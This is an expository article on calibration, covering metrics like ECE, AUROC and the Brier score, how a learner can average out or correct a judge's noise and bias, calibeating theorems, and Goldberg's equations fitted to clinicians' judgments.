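# How a learner can end up better calibrated than the judge that supervised it

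## What it means to be better calibrated than one's judge

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she states. A language model that attaches a confidence to each answer is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise for other confidence levels. Psychologists and meteorologists have studied calibration in people for decades, and machine-learning researchers now study it in models because people rely on stated probabilities when they make decisions.

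A model can learn how confident to be from a person or another model. The *judge* is the person or model whose reports, labels or written comments supervise that confidence. The *learner* is the model or equation fitted to what the judge supplies. Machine-learning papers usually call the judge the "teacher" and the learner the "student". The *outcome* is what turned out to be true, such as whether it rained or whether an answer was right.

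### Four measures

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides real forecasts that illustrate these definitions. The researchers had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. It was told to choose only conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. The same model family then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures that already had a solution or were incorrectly worded. The model proved or disproved nine of the remaining 87.

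| Probability stated | Problems | Mean probability | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

For a calibrated model, the mean probability in each row would match the share solved, but here it is far too high in every row. *Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is 61.7% minus 10.3%, or about 51 percentage points. A negative figure means underconfidence. Gaps of that size are unusual on ordinary questions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six question sets and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. But a single average can hide larger errors, because overconfidence and underconfidence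 cancel out. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, the models' confidence averaged 34.2% when the true chance of success was 9.6%, while on easy tests most models were underconfident.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents some of that cancelling. It is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The gaps in the table run from 45 to 90 points and their weighted average is 51.3, so the ECE is 0.513. It equals overconfidence here only because every gap has the same sign. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, and it depends on the grouping, since opposite errors inside one group still cancel. Khaitan and colleagues used five groups, while Michael and colleagues used eleven, the last reserved for answers with exactly 100% confidence.

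Neither measure registers whether a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. For that, researchers use *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The conjecture forecasts score 0.714. The 17 problems to which the model gave 75% or more include four of its nine successes, a rate of 23.5% against 7.1% for the rest. A mathematician deciding where to start would therefore gain from the ranking, and would be badly misled by the figures themselves. (Nine successes are few, and several of them share a proof strategy, so the 0.714 is a loose estimate.)

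The opposite combination is also possible. A model that states its own overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026) both report AUROC beside ECE.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. Stating 50% every time earns 0.25 whatever happens; the conjecture forecasts earned 0.351, which is worse. The score has a property that makes it hard to game. Suppose an event has a true chance *f* and a forecaster states *p*. Her expected score is then

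(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*),

which is smallest when *p* equals *f*. She gains nothing by exaggerating or by hedging. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

### Two rain forecasters

The formula has two terms, and only the first depends on the figure the forecaster states. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses the same split to show that calibration alone can mean little. Suppose it rains on every odd day and stays dry on every even day. One forecaster says 100% on the odd days and 0% on the even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, because it always rains when the first says 100%, never when she says 0%, and on half of the days when the second says 50%. But the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The paper adds a third forecaster, who says 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones.

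| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The two middle columns come from grouping the days into bins by forecast. Let *p* be a bin's forecast and *f* the fraction of its days on which it rained. The mean squared error within the bin is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*), because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. The average of the first term over all bins, weighted by their number of days, is the *calibration score*, which is like ECE but uses squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The same weighted average of the second term is the *refinement score*, which measures how much the weather still varies within the bins. The Brier score is exactly the sum of these two scores.

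The refinement score is also the Brier score that would remain if one replaced every label by the frequency observed in its bin. If it rained on 40% of the days with a forecast of 70%, one would write 40% on all of them. That repair turns the 75%-and-25% forecaster into the perfect one. It does nothing for the forecaster who always says 50%, whose single bin mixes wet days with dry ones, and no relabelling will separate them. (In hindsight the repair is trivial; Foster and Hart's word "calibeating" refers to making it as the days go by.)

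The Brier score of the conjecture forecasts splits in roughly the same way if we treat each row of the table as a bin. About 0.27 comes from wrong labels and about 0.08 from what remains inside the rows, so correcting the labels in hindsight would remove most of the error. But forecasting the overall success rate, 10.3%, for all 87 problems would score about 0.09, so the model's ranking of its own chances is real but improves the score only slightly.

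A learner can be better calibrated than its judge without being better informed. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee calibration in the long run whatever the weather does, and Foster and Hart conclude that one should test expertise by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. A learner could likewise beat its judge on calibration by stating its average accuracy as its confidence every time, while giving less information about each particular question.

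### Comparing models of different accuracy

ECE can also mislead in comparisons between a learner and its judge, because an overconfident model can lower its ECE just by getting more answers right. Suppose two models attach 100% confidence to every answer, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 90%. Their ECEs are one minus their accuracy, or 0.40 and 0.10. The second model looks four times better calibrated, though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their Brier scores are also 0.40 and 0.10, so switching to that measure does not help. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, give the general rule that when a model's confidence is constant, its ECE is the distance between that confidence and its accuracy.

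The effect is large in practice. In 40 comparisons between pairs of models, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. One of their remedies is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically leaves about 78% of a test. The model that had looked better calibrated then often turns out to be worse calibrated. The drawback is that this remedy discards every question that only one model got right.

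A learner may well be more accurate than its judge, and its ECE will then make it look better calibrated than it is. In *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote critiques of other models' confidence. GPT-4o itself had an ECE of 0.526 on a mathematics test on which it was right 44.5% of the time. If it had claimed complete certainty in every answer at that accuracy, its ECE would have been 0.555.

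One simple check compares a forecaster's Brier score with the *a*(1 − *a*) she would get by always stating her own accuracy, *a*, as her confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, with a Brier score of 0.103. The volunteer was right on only 70.5% but scored 0.105. With constant confidence, the model would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208, so judging which answers to trust improved the volunteer's score much more than the model's. One volunteer's result proves little about people in general, and a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, which made it easier to tell when to doubt some answers. Still, the comparison shows that forecasters with nearly equal Brier scores can differ greatly in how well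 they know which of their answers to trust.

### What a judge can supply

Suppose a learner answers a question with 90% confidence. A judge can respond in at least three ways, which require quite different things of the judge.

The judge can supply its own probability, say 60%. A learner that trains on such probabilities learns to reproduce them, including any systematic errors.

The judge can instead mark each answer right or wrong. These verdicts contain no probabilities, so the learner has to arrive at one by pooling many of them. If the judge marks as right 60 out of 100 answers that the learner gave with 90% confidence, then 60% would have been the better figure. The judge's own calibration doesn't affect this figure, but its marking errors do.

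A *critique*, finally, is a written assessment of whether the 90% is too high, too low or right, with reasons. Zong and colleagues favour critiques because, they argue, the exact confidence an answer deserves is hard to establish, whereas the direction of the error is easy to see once one knows whether the answer was right. This slightly overstates what one answer can show. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, so a single wrong answer does not show that 90% was too high. The critique needs further evidence, such as a visible gap in the reasoning, or the learner has to see enough critiques for chance results to average out.

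Skill at stating one's own confidence need not bring skill at spotting another's misplaced confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models the same answers, labeled either as the model's own or as a user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was labeled as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it, and expected calibration error (ECE) was worse by 0.10 to 0.26. This suggests that a model may be a less biased judge of others than of itself. The improvement in ECE when answers were labeled as a user's is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers asked about all four options of each question, three of which are wrong, so anything that lowered an overconfident model's confidence on every option would have improved ECE.

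A *reference answer*, the known correct answer to a test question, makes a much bigger difference to a judge, because comparing two answers is easier than solving the question. In *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), models marked 2,000 answers, half of them right, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked 94% correctly with the reference answer and 76% without it. Eleven of the twelve models compared lost between about 6 and 19 points without the reference, and the twelfth did no better than guessing either way. With references, GPT-4o scored 93% on this set but only 72.6% on a second set of 1,000 contested cases. Since 709 of those answers were wrong, a judge that failed every answer would have scored 70.9%.

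A reference answer also helps judges that give marks on a scale, but it makes them depend on the reference being right. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The official solution cut the average error of Claude Opus 4.5 from 12.0% of the available marks to 6.5%, close to the 5.1% by which human markers differed from their own majority. With a deliberately false solution, the error rose to 24.9%, and GPT-5.2's rose to 38.1%. The judges relied on the reference instead of checking the physics. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found nearly the reverse on factual questions. When the reference was replaced with a wrong name, many judges disregarded it and marked by what they already believed. The difference may be that a model has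 memorised the facts but has to work out the physics, though neither study settles this. In either case, a judge with a reference answer still uses its own beliefs when marking, which does harm when the reference is right and the judge's belief is false.

People show a related limit. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with the help of artificial advisers, some of them systematically overconfident or underconfident. Participants saw the correct direction after every trial and learned to rely on the advisers differently. But they fell well short of the best use of what they knew, even when the researchers described each adviser to them. This was because they did not consistently use their general impression of an adviser to correct the particular claim in front of them,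 which a critique has to do.

The question is therefore how a learner that trains on a judge's probabilities, verdicts or critiques can end up better calibrated than the judge, and when it picks up the judge's errors instead. The question needs separate answers for errors that vary from one report to the next and errors that recur in the same direction, and for judges who know the outcomes and judges who do not. It also matters whether a learner that ends up better calibrated has learned which of its answers to doubt or has only corrected its average confidence. The question is most pressing when the learner is more capable than the judge and the judge can no longer tell unaided whether the learner's answers are right.

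## What can be proved about removing a judge's errors

Some of the error in a judge's probabilities is *noise*, which varies from one report to the next and averages to zero. The rest is *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. A learner can remove noise without any outcomes by averaging the judge's reports. Averaging does not remove systematic error, and the learner needs outcomes to correct it. Both claims have short proofs, which are easiest to follow through one example.

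Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 in half of all cases (the likely ones) and 0.3 in the other half (the unlikely ones). In each case, the judge randomly adds or subtracts 0.2 from the true probability, with equal chance. It reports 0.9 or 0.5 on likely cases, and 0.5 or 0.1 on unlikely cases.

A quarter of its reports are 0.9, and on those cases the event happens 70% of the time. Another quarter are 0.1, and there it happens 30% of the time. The remaining half are 0.5 and come equally from likely and unlikely cases, so the event happens half the time. The calibration score is ¼(0.2²) + ½(0²) + ¼(0.2²) = 0.02. The refinement score is 0.23, because the cases that received 0.5 are a mixture of likely and unlikely ones. The Brier score is the sum of the two, 0.25, which is no better than always saying 0.5.

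### Averaging the judge's reports

Suppose a learner sees the kind of each case and the judge's report, but never the outcome. For each kind, it chooses the forecast with the smallest mean squared distance from the reports, which is their average. Its forecasts are therefore 0.7 and 0.3. They have a calibration score of 0 and a Brier score of 0.21, the best possible for a forecaster who knows only the kind of case.

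The general argument takes a few lines. For a given kind of case, let *q* be the true probability and write the judge's report as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *b* is the systematic error and *e* is noise with variance σ². Putting this report in place of *p* in the formula for the expected Brier score, (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and averaging over the noise gives the judge

*q*(1 − *q*) + *b*² + σ².

A learner that averages *n* reports with independent noise gets

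*q*(1 − *q*) + *b*² + σ²/*n*.

Only the last term has changed. It shrinks towards zero as reports accumulate, while *b*² stays the same. In the example, σ² is 0.04 and *b* is zero, so the learner scores 0.25 after one report on each kind of case, 0.214 after ten and 0.2104 after a hundred.

### Why noise looks like overconfidence

The judge in the example is right on average about each kind of case, but a calibration check would show that it is overconfident. When it reports 0.9, the event happens only 70% of the time, and when it reports 0.1, the event happens 30% of the time. This is a selection effect that statisticians call regression to the mean. The reports of 0.9 are exactly the ones that noise pushed upwards, so the true probabilities are less extreme than the reports.

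Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, used the effect to resolve a contradiction in psychology. Some researchers had grouped people's judgments by the true probability and found underconfidence, while others had grouped them by the stated probability and found overconfidence. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data by changing the grouping. A model that adds random error to a person's true judgment could also produce both results.

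A small change to the example reproduces this. Suppose the judge reports 0.8 or 0.5 on likely cases and 0.5 or 0.2 on unlikely ones. Its average report on likely cases is 0.65, which is underconfident because the true probability is 0.7. But the event happens only 70% of the time when the judge reports 0.8, so those reports are overconfident. A learner that averages the judge's reports keeps the underconfidence but not the overconfidence.

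Researchers still disagree about how much of the overconfidence that psychologists measure is noise of this sort. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, pooled almost 40,000 answers to two-choice questions from their own laboratory. A model with only this kind of statistical error, fitted to the data, came within about three percentage points of the observed calibration curve. They concluded that studies with general-knowledge questions offer very little support for a distinct mental bias towards overconfidence. However, a good fit shows only that error could produce the curve, and a model that includes a real bias might fit equally well.

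Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, objected that the oldest measure of overconfidence, mean confidence minus accuracy, doesn't depend on how the data are grouped. In their experiment, students predicted how other students had answered a personality questionnaire. Average confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points.

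The objection is correct, but the measure does not show where the gap comes from. Suppose the noisy judge in the example has to predict whether the event will happen and state its confidence in that answer. A report of 0.9 becomes "yes" with 90% confidence, a report of 0.1 becomes "no" with 90% confidence, and a report of 0.5 becomes a guess with 50% confidence. The judge is right on 70% of the confident answers and half of the guesses. Its mean confidence is 70% and its accuracy 60%, close to the students' figures, even though its reports contain no systematic error. Noise still affects the average because the judge picks whichever answer the noise favours. This doesn't show that the students were merely noisy, but it does mean that we cannot tell from a judge's overconfidence score how much of the overconfidence a learner will average out. In this example the learner averages out all of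 it, answering with 70% confidence every time and being right 70% of the time.

### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose the judge's reports are all 0.1 higher, so that they are 1.0 or 0.6 on likely cases and 0.6 or 0.2 on unlikely ones. The judge's calibration score rises to 0.03 and its Brier score to 0.26. The learner's averages become 0.8 and 0.4, so it inherits all of the added error. Its calibration score is 0.01 and its Brier score is 0.22. It is still better calibrated than the judge, but more reports would not bring it closer to the truth.

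An outcome, counted as 1 or 0, is an unbiased but very noisy report of the true probability, with a variance of 0.21 against the judge's 0.04. One report from the unbiased judge therefore gives the learner about as much information as five outcomes. But if the judge has the constant error of 0.1, even unlimited reports leave a squared error of 0.01. A learner could match that by taking the plain frequency of the event in 21 outcomes of each kind. A few reports are therefore useful for getting roughly the right answer, but outcomes are the better source for anyone who needs more precision than the judge's bias allows.

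Real people have both sorts of error. In *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability*, Khaw, Stevens and Woodford (2021) studied 11 people who watched rings being drawn from a virtual box and repeatedly estimated the chance that the next would be green. The proportion of green rings changed occasionally, without warning. Each person made 10,000 estimates, which the researchers compared with those of an ideal observer who had seen the same rings. The noise was about as large as in the example above. When the ideal estimate is 70%, the fitted equation puts about two-thirds of a typical person's reports between roughly 50% and 85%.

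The median estimate of the 11 people followed the true probability closely, but their individual estimates did not. Some people stayed too close to 50%, others went too far towards 0 and 100%, and these tendencies persisted over all ten sessions. Allowing each person a separate degree of exaggeration or timidity improved the equation's fit far more than allowing each a separate tendency to estimate too high or too low. Khaw and colleagues conclude that the estimates appeared unbiased in aggregate because the individual biases happened to balance.

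For a learner, having several judges rather than one therefore matters more than the number of reports. A learner trained on a single participant would learn that person's distortion, however many of the 10,000 estimates it used. A learner trained on all 11 participants would have been nearly unbiased, because their distortions differed and nearly cancelled out. That depended on the group being balanced, which nobody can confirm without knowing the true probabilities or the outcomes. Any bias shared by all the judges would remain.

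### When averaging fails

The formula above assumes that the noise is independent across reports. But people in the ring experiment moved their slider on only 8.8% of draws, so most of their reports repeated the previous one, including its error. If the noise in any two reports has a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* reports has a variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.25 and the noise in the example, that minimum is 0.01, the same squared error that the constant error of 0.1 produced.

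Some noise also does not average to zero. Juslin and colleagues point out that errors at the ends of the probability scale "have only one way to go". If the true probability is 0.95, a judge that adds or subtracts 0.2 but cannot report more than 1 will report either 1.0 or 0.75. The average is 0.875, so a learner that trains on these reports will be underconfident about nearly certain cases.

The learner must also be able to distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. If it can't, it averages all the reports and forecasts 0.5 every time. Its calibration score is then a perfect 0, but its Brier score is 0.25, no better than the judge's.

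The opposite failure is memorising. A learner flexible enough to fit each report separately will repeat the judge's 0.9 in one case and its 0.5 in another. It reproduces the judge's noise along with its knowledge, because it is in effect averaging with *n* = 1. To average over more reports, the learner has to treat different cases as the same kind, and when no two cases are identical, that requires some limit on how closely it fits the reports.

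Whether an error counts as noise therefore depends on the learner. Suppose the judge adds 0.2 when a case has a long description and subtracts 0.2 when it has a short one, though length has no bearing on the event. A learner that ignores length averages the error away and scores 0.21. A more perceptive learner that notices length does worse, because the error is systematic for it. It learns the pattern from the reports and scores 0.25, like the judge. Bounds for weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one's labels, depend on how much of the weaker model's error the stronger one can fit.

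Averaging can also destroy useful information. Suppose the likely cases are a mixture of two sorts, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the unlikely cases are a mixture of 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge recognises each sort and reports its probability exactly. These reports look just like the noisy judge's, but this judge has a Brier score of 0.17. A learner that cannot distinguish the sorts will average them into 0.7 and 0.3 and score 0.21. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the learner has lost some of the judge's information. If the judge doesn't remember its earlier answers, asking it about the same case several times could help to tell the two situations apart, since its answers would vary only if they contained fresh noise.

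### Relabelling from outcomes

A learner that can see outcomes can also correct the judge by replacing each label with the outcome frequency observed when the judge used it. The unbiased noisy judge's 0.9 becomes 0.7, its 0.1 becomes 0.3, and its 0.5 doesn't change. This reduces the calibration score from 0.02 to 0 and the Brier score to 0.23. It works equally well on the judge with the constant error, whose 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 become the same three frequencies.

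Relabelling cannot reach 0.21 because it doesn't separate the likely and unlikely cases that share a report of 0.5. Averaging separates them but leaves the constant error in place. A learner can separate the cases and remove the constant error by first averaging the biased judge's reports and then relabelling its own 0.8 and 0.4 from outcomes.

| Forecaster | Likely cases | Unlikely cases | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
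|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy judge | 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Noisy judge, relabelled | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Learner that averages the noisy judge | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Noisy judge with +0.1 | 1.0 or 0.6 | 0.6 or 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Learner that averages the judge with +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| The same learner, relabelled | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
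| Learner that averages the relabelled judge | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

In the last row the order is reversed, so the judge is corrected before the learner is trained on it. The relabelled judge reports 0.7 or 0.5 on likely cases, which average to 0.6, and the learner ends up underconfident. It is badly calibrated even though its judge is perfectly calibrated, but it still has the better Brier score. The relabelled judge is calibrated because its extreme reports have been made less extreme to allow for the noise in them. The learner averages the noise away but keeps the allowance, which is no longer needed. Averages of many people's forecasts have the same problem, and forecasting researchers correct it by pushing the average away from 50%. Outcomes should therefore be used to correct the learner's own forecasts, after the averaging.

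### Calibeating

A learner that has to forecast as it goes doesn't yet know the frequencies that relabelling requires. Foster and Hart proved that in the long run it can do almost as well as if it did. When the judge gives a forecast, their calibeating procedure instead forecasts how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the judge gave that same forecast. If the judge has said 0.9 on 40 past occasions and the event followed on 28 of them, the learner forecasts 0.7 the next time the judge says 0.9. The learner's Brier score is lower than the judge's by at least the judge's calibration score, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero over time.

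The proof treats each of the judge's labels separately. For a given label, let *x*₁, *x*₂, … , *x*ₙ be the outcomes on the occasions when the judge used it, each 1 or 0. Someone with hindsight would predict the average of all *n* outcomes every time, and their total squared error would be *S*ₙ, the sum of squares around that average. The learner instead predicts the average of the outcomes so far, so its error on occasion *i* is *d*ᵢ, the distance between *x*ᵢ and that running average.

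When a new outcome arrives, *S* grows by slightly less than the learner's squared error. To see this, shift the scale so that the old average is zero. The new outcome is then at *d*ₙ and the new average at *d*ₙ/*n*. The sum of squares around an average equals the sum of squares around zero minus *n* times the square of the average, so

*S*ₙ = *S*ₙ₋₁ + *d*ₙ² − *n*(*d*ₙ/*n*)² = *S*ₙ₋₁ + (1 − 1/*n*)*d*ₙ².

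On occasion *i*, then, the learner loses only *d*ᵢ²/*i* more than hindsight does. Since no error exceeds 1, its total excess over *n* occasions is at most 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n*, which is no more than ln *n* + 1. Adding up over *N* different labels and dividing by the total number of cases, *t*, gives

learner's Brier score ≤ judge's refinement score + *N*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*.

The refinement score is the judge's Brier score minus its calibration score, so this is the promised result. The argument does not require the outcomes to follow any probability, stable or not. It would hold even if an adversary chose both the judge's forecasts and the outcomes to make the learner perform badly.

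The noisy judge in the example uses three labels. After 1,000 cases the error term is at most 0.024, slightly more than the 0.02 that relabelling could gain, so the theorem does not yet guarantee any improvement. After 10,000 cases the error term is at most 0.003. Foster and Hart also give a version with a bound a quarter as large, or 0.006 after 1,000 cases. In this version the learner begins each label as if it had already seen one outcome of one half, which protects it from extreme forecasts based on one or two cases. No procedure can guarantee an error that shrinks at a faster rate than ln *t*/*t*.

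Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Calibeating Made Simple* that calibeating is equivalent to learning the best constant forecast separately for each label the judge uses. The number of labels matters so much because the learner starts from nothing with each new one. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a learner that knows only the judge's past labels and the outcomes cannot avoid this dependence on the number of labels.

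The guarantee for arbitrary sequences is a little weaker than it sounds, because it compares the learner with the best *fixed* correction of each label. Suppose the judge forecasts 0.6 for two years, and the event happens 50% of the time in the first year and 70% in the second. The judge is perfectly calibrated over the whole period, so the theorem guarantees no improvement, though anyone who noticed the change could have forecast better.

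### What calibeating cannot do

Calibeating adds no information. If the event never happened, or always did, the judge's refinement score would be zero whatever labels it used, so no learner can be guaranteed to beat that score on every sequence. To get below 0.23 in the example, the learner must sort the cases more finely. The labels it corrects need not be probabilities, and a second report from the same judge can serve as an additional label. A case that receives 0.9 and 0.5 must be a likely one, and only the pair 0.5 and 0.5 leaves it unclear whether the case is likely or unlikely. Relabelling each pair from outcomes lowers the Brier score to 0.22, whereas averaging the two reports gives 0.23. Foster and Hart note in an addendum that correcting combinations of forecasts does at least as well in the long run as the best weighted average of the forecasts. But the learner needs outcomes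 for every combination, and three labels make nine ordered pairs with two reports and 243 combinations with five.

The judge must also reuse its labels often. Suppose it uses every label exactly twice, and the event fails to happen the first time and happens the second. The best correction in hindsight replaces each label with 0.5, for an average squared error of 0.25. The learner has no data on a label at its first use and forecasts 0 at the second, when the event occurs, so its average squared error is at least 0.5. A judge that states its confidence to four decimal places comes close to this case because it rarely repeats a figure, so the learner has to round the figures into groups before it can learn from them.

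A learner that calibeats its judge need not be calibrated itself, because the theorem bounds its Brier score but not how that score divides between calibration and refinement. Ordinarily, each label has a stable frequency behind it, so the running averages converge and this hardly matters. On arbitrary sequences, however, the learner must randomise to guarantee calibration. Otherwise the event could happen exactly when the learner forecasts less than 0.5, which would make every forecast off by at least 0.5. Foster and Hart construct a randomised procedure that is calibrated and also calibeats the judge. Chen and colleagues give one for yes-or-no events that does both while calibeating at the fastest possible rate.

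The guaranteed improvement also depends on measuring error by something like the Brier score. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) asked whether it holds for other proper scoring rules, which matters in practice because every decision based on a forecast implies its own scoring rule. They found that a calibrated forecaster is calibrated under every bounded proper rule, but that a forecaster can calibeat another under the Brier score and fail to do so under a different rule. The simple procedure of copying past frequencies works for every rule that changes smoothly with the forecast, but can fail for rules with a sudden jump.

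A person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is 50% or more has such a rule. Suppose the days under one label alternate between dry and wet, starting dry, and each forecast is the past frequency of rain on those days. The forecast is then below one half before each wet day and exactly one half before each dry day after the first. The person has no umbrella on any wet day and carries one on every dry day after the first, whereas a fixed forecast would have led to the right choice half the time. Chen and colleagues show that adding suitable random noise to the past record prevents this for all bounded rules, but slows learning. The average excess loss then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases.

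Finally, the learner has to see correct outcomes. If it sees only right-or-wrong verdicts from a judge that makes mistakes, it learns how often the verdicts are favourable instead of how often the answers are correct. But it may not need many outcomes. The learner that averaged the judge with the constant error has only that constant left to estimate, and it can pool the outcomes of all its cases to do so. With 100 outcomes, the expected squared error of the estimate is about 0.002, a fifth of the squared error the constant caused, and this holds for a thousand kinds of case as well as for two. Recalibration curves with one or two parameters, such as those that forecasting researchers fit to log-odds, need few outcomes for the same reason. Both methods depend on the error having the assumed shape. If a judge is 0.1 too high on likely cases and 0.1 too low on unlikely ones, its average error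 is zero, so a learner that looks only for a constant will find nothing to correct.

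## Studies of human experts and equations fitted to their decisions

The averaging learner in the examples above needs many reports on cases of the same kind. Real cases are seldom identical, and psychologists who study expert judgment have long got round this with an equation. They ask an expert to judge a large number of cases, each described by the same few numbers, and then find the equation that best predicts the expert's judgments from those numbers. The fitting uses no outcomes. The expert's decisions are the equation's only training data, yet its predictions often turn out to be closer to the truth than the decisions themselves. Researchers call this *judgmental bootstrapping*, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. (It has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap, a method of resampling data.)

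### Goldberg's test

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried the method on ratings that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists of varying experience had to distinguish psychosis, which involves a loss of contact with reality, from neurosis, an older term for milder disorders such as anxiety. They read the test profiles of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire, and they rated it on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

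For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear equation, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He measured how strongly the ratings correlated with the true diagnoses, and did the same for the equation's predictions. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

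| | Psychologists' ratings | Equations fitted to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average of all 29 ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Twenty-five of the 29 equations were more accurate than the psychologist whose decisions they were fitted to, and none of the other four was worse by more than 0.01. The gains were modest, at 0.03 on average and 0.07 at most. The best equation was fitted to the decisions of the psychologist who ranked third.

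These equations had been fitted to the psychologists' opinions of the same patients used in the comparison, so Goldberg also fitted equations to their opinions of some patients and compared psychologist and equation on the rest. The equation did better in 79% of comparisons when it was fitted to 123 patients, and in 72% when it was fitted to 86. An equation fitted to about a hundred of an expert's ratings therefore usually outperformed that expert on new patients. In a separate analysis of 200 patients from a single clinic, equations fitted to a third of the patients beat 28 of the 29 psychologists on the rest, but when only 33 patients were used to estimate the 11 weights, the share they beat fell to 62%.

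### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained the result with the *lens model equation*, named after Egon Brunswik's picture of a person who perceives the world only through a set of imperfect clues, or *cues*. Here the cues are the 11 test scores. The equation splits a judge's accuracy, *r*ₐ, into four quantities:

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

| Symbol | Meaning | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
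|---|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | Correlation between the diagnoses and the best linear equation for predicting them | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the linear equation fitted to them | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| *G* | Correlation between the predictions of those two equations | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |

We can derive it by putting the ratings and the diagnoses on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, then splitting each into the part that its linear equation predicts and a remainder. Least-squares fitting makes each remainder uncorrelated with every cue, and therefore with both predicted parts. The correlation between rating and diagnosis is then the covariance of the predicted parts plus the covariance of the remainders. The predicted parts have standard deviations *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ and correlation *G*,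 which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − *R*ₛ²) and √(1 − *R*ₑ²) and correlation *C*, which gives the second.

Replacing the judge with the fitted equation discards the judge's remainder and sets *R*ₛ to 1. The accuracy of the fitted equation, *r*ₘ, is therefore *GR*ₑ, and its advantage over the judge is

*r*ₘ − *r*ₐ = *GR*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

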